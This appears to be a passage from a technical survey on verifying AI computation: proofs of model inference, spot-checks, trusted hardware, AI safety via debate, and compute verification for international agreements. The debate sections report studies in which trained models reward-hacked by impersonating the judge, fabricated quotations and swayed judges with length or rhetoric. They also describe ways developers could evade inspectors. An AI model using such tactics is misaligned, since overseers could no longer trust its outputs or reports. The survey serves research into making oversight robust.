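Not every validity proof keeps the model weights secret. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal the weights, and therefore recommends the system for public models. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

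Song describes a subtler leak through failed proofs. Most proof systems work on an integer copy of the model, which sometimes produces a different token from the floating-point original. When that happens, an honest provider that served the original cannot prove its answer. These failures depend on values inside the model that should stay hidden, so someone who sends enough requests can use the failures to learn about those values.

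Sable avoids this by requiring the provider to serve the integer model itself, which is slightly worse than the original. Its most likely next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time, compared with 95.5% for a common 8-bit floating-point version. It scores 81.8% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. Proving floating-point arithmetic directly would preserve the original, but *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that simulating it could make proving more than 1,200 times slower than with integers.

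Integers carry a separate risk because proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. On a clock with 13 hours, 7 + 9 comes to 3, so a provider could report 3 where the true sum is 16 and still satisfy the equation. Sable's arithmetic wraps around at about 2.1 billion, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach a quarter of that. Solberg therefore proves limits on every value so that no sum can wrap around.

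Neither validity proofs nor dispute games remove the need to trust software. FlashProve proves its protocol correct in Lean but only tests the C++ and GPU programs that implement it. A bug in a proof checker could let false answers through, just like the faults in Optimism's virtual machine.

### Checking a random part of the work

A provider can save most of the cost of a proof if the client checks only part of the computation. Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to all the activations in a Merkle tree. The client then follows a random path through the network:

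1. It picks a neuron in the output layer.
2. It asks for that neuron's activation, the activations that feed into it and the committed weights.
3. It recomputes the neuron and rejects the answer if the result is wrong.
4. It picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

Checking unrelated neurons worked badly because, when two models give different answers, the differences mostly appear in the later layers. A path always passes through those layers and ends at an input that the provider cannot change.

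Committing to the activations of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof. This is about 67,000 times faster, but the guarantee is much weaker. Anchuri and colleagues call it "other-model soundness", meaning that the client can detect a provider that used a model with substantially different behaviour. In their experiments, no such model passed and several attempts to forge a convincing set of activations failed, but a cleverer forgery may exist.

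Checking paths can easily miss small changes. Suppose a provider alters one activation in a layer of 4,096 neurons and computes everything after it correctly. Each path has roughly a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through the altered neuron, so 100 paths would find it only about 2.4% of the time. A dispute game would find it whenever an honest challenger took part. Checking paths is better suited to repeated audits of a provider that might substitute a cheaper model to save money, especially if there is a penalty for being caught.

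Song combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider serves its usual floating-point model, commits to the values it computed, and then proves that randomly chosen blocks are correct to within rounding error. If more than half the work is bad, each sample has at least an even chance of exposing it. With 105 samples, a cheating provider would escape detection with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so its chance of escaping even once in 2⁶⁴ attempts is negligible.

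However, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every answer and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% takes 691 samples instead of 105 for each of the three kinds of check, which increases the work of proving about 6.6 times. The system is also still slow, taking 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, even with a weaker guarantee than the one just described. *Seal, Then Sample* proves sampled layers of larger models, up to Llama-2-70B, but reports only one run at that size.

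*Maverick* (2026) gives the client a way to check without a proof from the provider. The underlying idea works with the matrix from the Agatha example, which has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The client picks secret numbers 3 and 5 and computes 3 × (1, 2) + 5 × (3, 4) = (18, 26) once. When the provider claims that the matrix times (5, 6) is (17, 39), the client compares two numbers:

- from its stored row: 18 × 5 + 26 × 6 = 246
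- from the claimed result: 3 × 17 + 5 × 39 = 246

A false result of (18, 39) would give 249 instead of 246. For Llama 4, the client stores 3.3 GB instead of about 400 GB of weights, and the provider does no extra work. But only this client can rely on the check, because a provider that learned the secret numbers could send the false result (12, 42), which also gives 246.

### Proving only the disputed part

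A dispute game could also end with a validity proof. Once the parties had narrowed their disagreement to one layer or training step, the provider would prove that part instead of continuing down to a single instruction. Optimism, Base and the designers of Dave use or plan similar combinations for rollups, and opML already proves the starting memory of its second game. No such system appears to exist yet for a language model's layers.

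If k is 50, proving one step of an 8,000-step training run would take 0.6% as much computation as the run. Sable would take roughly 1.5 seconds to prove one of Qwen2.5-32B's 64 layers for 4,096 tokens. The referee would not need the layer's weights, and the parties would skip the 27 rounds opML takes to search a single operator's instructions in the earlier example. But Sable's proofs are too large for a smart contract, so the provider would have to compress them first. Solberg has built only part of the software for this.

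Even with a proof at the end of the dispute, the challenger would need the weights to find the error, so the dispute would not be entirely private.

### Trusted hardware with a dispute as a fallback

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* relies on hardware first and uses a dispute only if something goes wrong. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected mode of an H100 GPU meant to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing the computation. The hardware signs hashes of the prompt and answer, along with a fingerprint of the program. A client that trusts the manufacturer can use the answer within a second.

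Because attackers have broken protected hardware before, the system still lets a challenger dispute the answer and start the search over layers described earlier. It also selects a few answers at random and requires the provider to supply a zero-knowledge proof for them.

The paper estimates the average computation per answer as that of the protected run, about 1.15 ordinary runs, plus the fraction of answers selected for proof times k, the number of ordinary runs equivalent to one proof. If 1% of answers are selected and k is 50, the total is 1.65 ordinary runs. But the paper assumes that k is between 1,000 and 10,000, which would raise the total to between about 11 and 101 ordinary runs, far from the near-native speed it claims.

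The paper's algorithm requires less proving than its formula implies, because it selects 1% of batches and checks only one answer in each. With 100 answers per batch, the provider has to prove one answer in 10,000. The random check would almost certainly miss a single false answer, so the client would have to rely on the hardware or a challenger.

Challengers may be unable to check private requests. A challenger has to rerun the model on the same prompt to notice an error, but clients encrypt their prompts so that only the protected hardware can read them. Unless somebody gives challengers the prompt, the fallback doesn't work for these requests. The performance figures come from simulations, which don't show whether challengers could check private requests in practice.

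### Proofs about inexact arithmetic

Cryptographers have begun to design proofs in which both the prover and the verifier round their numbers. In 2026, Bitan and colleagues adapted the sum-check protocol, a standard way to prove a claim about a very long sum, to allow this rounding. They left proofs of whole computations for later work. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to circuits of additions and multiplications.

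Ordinary proofs work because a false claim leads to an equation that almost never holds at a random point. With rounded numbers, a false equation can very nearly hold, and a dishonest provider can shrink its error a little in each round until the error falls below the tolerance.

Zamir found that with layer-by-layer tolerances, tiny errors could grow into a completely different answer. Das and colleagues address this weakness by working backwards from the input to set the tolerance of every check, so that a large error in the output must leave a detectable error at each later check. Their protocol has two error limits. The client always accepts an honest provider whose output is within the smaller limit of the exact answer, and almost always rejects any output beyond the larger one. Outputs between the two limits carry no guarantee.

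Das and colleagues give proofs and estimates of how the work grows, but no implementation or timings. Their circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so applying the protocol to a language model would require approximating its exponentials and maxima or adding ways to check them. The protocol also compares the output with the exact answer, whereas a GPU's answer contains rounding errors from every layer. The number of digits their proof requires grows roughly in proportion to circuit depth, while a model running in BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits at any depth.

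## From disputes about computation to AI safety via debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a contest much like a dispute game to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers. This works badly when raters cannot tell a good answer from one that only sounds good, as with a very long legal contract.

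In debate, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point about passports, rather than compare beaches and climates. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

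The parts of a dispute game correspond roughly to parts of a debate:

| Dispute game | Debate |
|---|---|
| Provider and challenger | Two AI debaters, often copies of one model |
| Referee | A human judge, or a weaker AI model |
| Agreed program and input | The question, and evidence that both debaters can quote |
| Trace | The tree of all possible arguments and replies |
| Bisection | Replies that narrow the debate to one claim |
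| Recomputing one step | Judging the last contested claim |
| Commitment | Stating an answer in advance and sticking to it |
| Bond | Reward that the loser gives up to the winner |

Commitments also help the honest player in debate. Irving and colleagues had an image classifier judge handwritten digits from six pixels, and it recognized 59.4% of them when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit beforehand, and 74.4% when any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar.

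Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question, but they also studied what a perfect judge could achieve in theory.

### What a weak judge can settle

In the theoretical version, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It can solve the problems in the class P by itself. If one prover gives it a solution to check, it can settle the problems in NP. With two debaters who have unlimited computing power, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time.

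A debate with two moves shows where the extra power comes from. Alice says "left" or "right", Bob does the same, and Alice wins if the resulting statement is true:

| | Bob says left | Bob says right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says left | True | False |
| Alice says right | True | True |

Alice wins by saying "right", whatever Bob replies. If the bottom right entry were false, Bob could always win by saying "right". So when both play well, the outcome depends on the whole table, although the judge checks only one entry. A debate with 100 such moves has 2^100 possible endings, and the judge still checks only one.

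Bisection extends this to every problem in PSPACE. A machine whose state fits into 100 bits has at most 2^100 states, so it must stop within that many steps or repeat itself forever. Alice states the result and the state at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half he disputes. After about 100 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. PSPACE is also the upper limit, because a computer can work out who should win a debate by exploring the tree of possible debates one path at a time, storing only the current path.

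A single prover can convince a judge of any true claim in PSPACE if the judge asks random questions and accepts a small chance of error. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this result does not carry over to computations that consult human judgement, because its proof turns the computation into algebra and nobody can write human judgement down as a program. The debate result still applies to these computations, since the judge can ask a person about the last contested step.

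Feige and Kilian's refereed games can decide problems beyond PSPACE, up to all of EXP, the exponential-time problems. In these games the referee can question the players privately and compare their answers, whereas debaters see everything their opponent says. If each player gets only one turn, taken at the same time, the games can decide only problems in PSPACE, according to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*. Barnes and Christiano later added private questioning to debate as "cross-examination", in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know what has been said since. This extends debate to the still larger class NEXP.

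The judge also reads very little. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed that a judge who tosses a few coins can decide debates about PSPACE problems by reading a constant number of bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without coins that closely resembles a fraud proof. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, and Bob names one that is wrong. For a circuit with 2^30 gates, about a billion, the judge reads 33 bits: 30 for the gate's number, one for its output and two for its inputs.

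### Limiting the honest debater's work

Unlimited computing power is an unrealistic assumption. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below some 100-digit number. To expose her by bisection, Bob has to know how many primes lie in each half of the disputed range, and no known method could count them in a reasonable time.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs time on the order of T log T for a computation of T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol with cross-examination, Alice writes out the whole trace, Bob names a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. Some steps may require human judgement, but the number of human judgements the judge needs does not depend on T.

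People also disagree with one another, so a second protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has been told to leave out studies with clear flaws. She estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in one study. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

This protocol requires that small errors in the estimates have a limited effect on the final answer. If each estimate is off by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K points, and the number of judgements grows with K². For a fixed K this number is constant, but it can be large. The published protocol would take about 20 million judgements of the disputed step even with K = 1, though a practical version could presumably manage with far fewer.

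Once training is over, users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw, which amounts to optimistic verification with Bob as the challenger.

The method requires Alice to write out an argument that a person could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to explore only part of the argument, splitting it into smaller claims as they go.

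### Obfuscated arguments

In a dispute game, an honest challenger always knows where to look for an error because it has run the same program and can compare traces. In a debate, the dishonest side chooses how to split up its own argument, and the honest side has no trace to check it against.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes how this went wrong in 2020, when people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could build long arguments that both sides knew were wrong somewhere, but neither side could find the faulty step.

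Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that there are none and splits this into two claims, that there are no factors below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot reliably say which without factoring the number. If it guesses wrong often enough, the debate ends on a true statement and the dishonest debater wins.

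Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than running the test. The physics arguments were more troubling because they looked just like honest ones. An honest argument can also have many steps that all have to be right, and a judge who checks a few steps of either kind of argument will probably find nothing wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish only what the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. They had hoped for much more, since an expert can be justifiably sure of something without being able to spell out every step for a layperson.

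### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
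4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates turn out to be. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 1 point, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she cannot find herself.

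Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim by expressing a little doubt about every part of it. An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn it. An argument that needs all of 100 subclaims to be true has ρ = 100, so if each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that the conclusion is wrong could be as high as 100%.

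A computation trace is as fragile as an argument can be, since one wrong step can spoil the result. Dispute games still work because the honest party can find the wrong step. Prover-estimator debate suits arguments that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, and it rejects fragile arguments even when they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol cannot distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones.

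They prove that Bob can compete with Alice using not much more computing power than she does. However, their bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. The factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so Alice can make only a few subclaims at a time. The original proof also defined stability incorrectly. A revised version in July 2026, with three additional authors, corrected the definition and the main theorem.

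If an argument is robust enough, a second debater may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful, and they designed protocols with a single prover. These protocols work if the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. If the answer can withstand errors in 1% of the judgements, the judge needs to check on the order of 100 of them at random. But if a single error among a million judgements can change the answer, that many checks will almost certainly miss it. A capable opponent is much more useful in such cases, provided it can find the error.

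### Judges who make mistakes

A smart contract executes a disputed step correctly unless its software has a bug, but a human judge can be wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether their 2023 results hold when people give wrong answers to some questions.

The best recent evidence for debate with human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three statements of up to 100 words from each copy. The share of people choosing the correct answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, the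 share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Even after the debate, more than two in five people chose the false answer. The improvement is useful for a training signal, but a dispute game would be worthless with a referee who is wrong this often.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway judges regardless of the truth. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side argued for the real culprit and the other for an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a manipulative style: needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or repeated appeals to information given early on. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6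 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

The true effect could be from about 3 to 14 points, and none of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, which probably made the effect larger. But their debaters followed written instructions, while a model trained to win debates could discover much better tricks.

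### Training with debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether this happens in training. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary training, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether it was right. In debate training, the same model also played Bob, who criticized the solution before the judge ruled. The judge didn't have the correct answers, but Kenton and colleagues used them to measure the results.

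Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another player. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy held steady near its peak:

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
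| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability is valuable because developers without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

Debate also gave Bob a chance to fool the judge. In early tests he wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting him to 150 words, which also left him less room to explain subtle errors. When they used a weaker judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate. They see their results as encouraging, but expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. In a dispute game, a long or forceful message doesn't help a party, because the referee only compares hashes and recomputes a step.

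Results without training are mixed. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, but not consistently otherwise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used coding and logic problems in which the judge could see everything. One model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, hearing the critic as well as the proposer raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

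In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and made no difference. Judges in those pairings tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of checking it. Further replies after the first criticism did not measurably help in any pairing. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit fairly well with the theory that a judge benefits only when the opponent can find the error and the judge then checks it.

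### Shared flaws

The two debaters are often copies of the same model, as in the experiments by Carro and Kenton and their colleagues. If the model has a false belief, both copies may fail to question it, just as two providers with the same faulty software would report the same wrong result. The one-honest-party assumption then fails even though neither side is lying or colluding.

A panel of AI judges has a similar problem, because its members can make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often this happens with copies of a judge. For models in the Qwen3 family, the correlation between their errors was 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. By the usual formula for correlated votes, ten judges with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about as much as one. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent.

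Carro and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they combined people's verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose to 65.3%, from 45.8% before the debate. This was the best result in any of their human experiments. Voting did not significantly help panels of AI judges, and increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not help.

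## Uses in AI governance and the accounting of compute

A regulator or a rival state may want to check computations that it did not order. It may ask whether an AI developer trained a declared model with the data, code and amount of computation that the developer stated, and whether the developer also carried out a large undeclared training run. The developer then takes the provider's role. A dispute game can help only with the declared run, because a challenger needs a claim to dispute.

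Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider agreements between states about projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide verification into four tasks, and a dispute game is useful mainly for one of them:

| What an inspector wants to establish | What a dispute game could contribute |
|---|---|
| Declared runs produced their models as described | It can expose a false step, if a challenger can rerun the work |
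| The declared models, data and code obey the rules | It can confirm a test score, but not that the test was a good one |
| Known data centres did no other large work | Nothing |
| No hidden data centres exist | Nothing |

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, mentions possible rules on total computation, the type of training data, the share of reinforcement learning and benchmark performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that model evaluations are authentic. Of these tasks, only confirming evaluations would suit a dispute game, since running a model on test questions is ordinary inference.

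### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit's proposal covers both declared and undeclared runs. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip pauses the chip and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer keeps the weights themselves, and the chip keeps the hash.
2. For every run, the developer saves a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints. It gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript.
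3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must point to the transcript of the run that produced those weights. A computer cluster that both sides trust reruns parts of the transcript and compares the results with the recorded ones.

A secret run would leave hashes that match no declared transcript. The developer can therefore no longer avoid the question by saying nothing.

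Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100 GPUs, and a secret run goes 10²⁵ operations past the legal limit. Snapshots from before the run passed the limit don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped in time. If the chips work at full speed and finish the illegal part in 30 days, that part occupies about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one from that period. Each inspection then has a 3.6% chance of finding evidence, and 63 inspections a month give a 90% chance of finding some.

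Shavit estimated that if there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine 232,000 of them a year to catch a training run of this size. About 232 inspectors could do this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The estimate assumes that inspectors know who owns every chip and that every chip makes snapshots. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features. Some owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit's scheme would have to exempt some chips until there is a reliable way to recognize large training runs.

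A developer could also forge a transcript, for example by claiming that the weights on a chip were the random starting point of a new run, or by reporting one long run as several short ones. Shavit would therefore require the starting weights to be generated from a short seed by a known random number generator. The developer could also commit to its data and settings before training. However, nobody had a proven method for telling genuine transcripts from forged ones, and Shavit left this as an open problem.

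### What 300 reruns can find

Both Shavit and Baker et al. propose that inspectors rerun randomly chosen segments of training between neighbouring checkpoints. If 1% of the segments are false, the probability that 300 random segments are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. The number of segments they need to check hardly depends on the length of the run, so they repeat 3% of the work in a run of 10,000 segments and 0.3% in a run of 100,000.

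The calculation assumes that the developer committed to every segment before it learned which ones the inspectors would pick, and that the picks are truly random. It also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment, which requires either identical results or a tolerance that cheating cannot fit within. The shakiest assumption is the 1%, because the developer decides how many segments to falsify. For a run with 10,000 segments, the figures are:

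| False segments | Chance that 300 reruns find one | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

A developer that trained on banned data throughout but declared a different dataset would probably have to falsify a large share of the transcript, so sampling should catch it. Baker and colleagues warn that a "glue-ing" attack, in which a developer joins records from different runs, is harder to catch because only the segments at the joins are false and the rest rerun correctly. They suggest applying tests that take little compute to all segments, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

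Inspectors can also concentrate on steps that look suspicious. Xia and colleagues rank training steps by the developer's reported changes in error and weights, and draw extra samples from the top of the list. In their tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, the top group included 9 of 15 steps with altered learning rates, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the ranking was informative. In a case where it missed the skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling. A developer that knows the ranking rule can also smooth the changes it reports to avoid the extra samples.

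A challenger that reran everything would find even a single false segment, but it would cost much more. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours if the chips run at 40% of their top speed. At $2.50 an hour, a full rerun would cost about $170 million, while rerunning 3% would cost about $5 million.

### Neutral clusters and network taps

Developers will not hand their weights and data to a rival's inspectors. Shavit therefore proposes a trusted cluster with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The developer loads the weights and data, and the cluster checks them against hashes the inspectors already hold. It then reruns the chosen segments and reports only whether they passed. Baker and colleagues also rely on such clusters, which both sides would physically secure.

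*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes collecting the evidence outside the chips, using a device designed for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves, and inspectors can later demand the data behind any hash for a replay in a separate secure facility. An optical splitter lets the developer see every bit that the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust the other's processor. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random challenges would expose this with 96% probability.

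The device should make it hard to get the results of an undeclared computation out of the data centre, but it does not prevent the computation itself, and it does nothing about hidden data centres. It builds on the "digital perimeters" that Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). These perimeters also commit to a cluster's traffic.

Shavit's protocol, the reruns that Baker and colleagues describe and the replays that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have in mind all use sampling. None of them is a dispute game, in which two parties search for the step where their computations diverge. Dispute games for training, such as Verde, come from work on verification for commercial customers. Shavit gets closest in a footnote, which suggests that inspectors could ask for additional checkpoints between two existing ones. The developer would recompute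 these in its own data centre, so the neutral cluster could be smaller. This resembles one round of a search, but no challenger provides a competing answer.

### A rival as challenger

Commercial challengers may not bother to check when cheating is rare. A rival has a stronger motive to check, because exposing a violation removes the other side's advantage. Rivals are also less likely to collude than a developer and its hired auditor.

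Suppose State A declares that its new model's training data contained nothing about pathogens. It gives the declared dataset and settings to a neutral facility, where software that State B has approved repeats the training and ends with a different hash. State B disputes the declaration, and the search leads to a step where A's record contains the hash of a document that is not in the declared dataset. The referee can see this without running any part of the model, and other governments can check the same evidence.

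State B also has a motive to accuse A falsely, to slow A's work or damage A's reputation. In Shavit's scheme, a failed rerun leads to an investigation, in which A might blame the neutral cluster and B might blame A. A dispute game would narrow the disagreement to one operator, which a neutral country could recompute on modest hardware. If A had trained the model as declared, the game would show that B's accusation was wrong.

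Rivals might still fail to police each other. If both are breaking the agreement, each may keep quiet to avoid a counter-accusation. A state could also start disputes it expects to lose in order to burden its rival, a tactic known as griefing.

### Secrets, hardware and penalties

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. An ordinary dispute game falls short of this because the challenger needs the weights and data. Moving the challenger's rerun into a neutral facility would help, but the facility would need enough chips to repeat an entire frontier training run. An inspector who reran only a sample would need far fewer. The run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, so 1,000 chips could rerun 3% of it in about three months, while a full rerun would take them eight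 years.

Even the last step of a dispute can reveal some of the model's weights, since they may be among the inputs to the disputed operator. The referee would therefore have to work inside the facility too. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid these disclosures, but they are still far too slow for training at this scale.

The neutral facility also needs hardware that gives the same results as the developer's. Software emulation could help the referee when one side cannot obtain the other's chips or does not trust them. Cankaya reproduced a complete forward pass of a 4-billion-parameter language model on an ordinary processor, but this demonstration of inference did not cover training.

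Reproducible training, such as OPEN-1B's, has so far worked only at a much smaller scale than frontier developers need. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but trained only small sets of added weights. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data as it learns, so the developer cannot commit to that data beforehand. The trace would have to include the generated text and the outputs of any outside programs the model used.

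A perfect rerun can also confirm a fraudulent declaration. Baker and colleagues imagine "training" code that copies finished weights out of the "data". Rerunning this code would produce the declared model, so an honest challenger would have nothing to dispute. Inspectors would have to notice that the code does not train anything, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking that it has the structure of gradient descent, with a forward pass, a backward pass and an update, and that the data come in a verifiably random order.

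Enforcing penalties is a further obstacle. On a blockchain, the loser forfeits a bond, but a state is unlikely to deposit enough to outweigh a strategic advantage, and a smart contract cannot force it to obey a treaty. A domestic regulator can impose civil or criminal penalties. Between states, the options Baker and colleagues list include sanctions, export controls, withdrawing security guarantees and ending one's own compliance. They hope the threat would be enough, because carrying it out would hurt both sides. Deadlines would also need penalties to back them. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, much as a party that stops answering loses a dispute game.

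### Counting operations

Agreements may set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as an amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible. A verified computational graph makes it easy to count the operations in a declared run. Multiplying a weight matrix by the data for one token takes one multiplication and about one addition per weight. The backward pass needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find the gradient for the weights and one to pass the gradient back to earlier layers. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token.

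DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9 × 10²³ operations, close to the 5.76 × 10²³ that Shavit lists. For an exact figure, an inspector can add up the operations performed by each operator in the graph and multiply by the number of steps. This requires the sizes of the arrays but not their contents, so it reveals the model's design but not its weights. If a developer left out some layers to make the run look smaller, a challenger's records would not match.

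The total for declared runs becomes more useful when inspectors compare it with what the chips could have done, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and power meters show that they were active for 60 days:

- Time available: 10,000 chips × 1,440 hours = 14.4 million chip-hours.
- Declared run: 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.
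- Time this should take at 40% of top speed: 10.4 million chip-hours.
- Time unaccounted for: 4.0 million chip-hours, enough for another 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

The developer may have hidden a run of that size, or its chips may have reached only 29% of their top speed. Baker and colleagues note that the share of a chip's capacity in use can vary from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If a verifier assumes high efficiency, a developer has less room to hide a run, but an honest, inefficient developer has more trouble accounting for its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical help.

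A developer could also exaggerate its declared work to hide a secret run, either by declaring the same run twice or by adding operators whose results the model never uses. A dispute game offers little protection because it can show that a result is correct without showing that anyone performed all the declared computation. Both copies of the run would pass. The unused operators do not affect the weights, so in Verde a provider could skip them except in steps for which it has to supply records. Baker and colleagues would search for duplicates and use compilers to find unused calculations.

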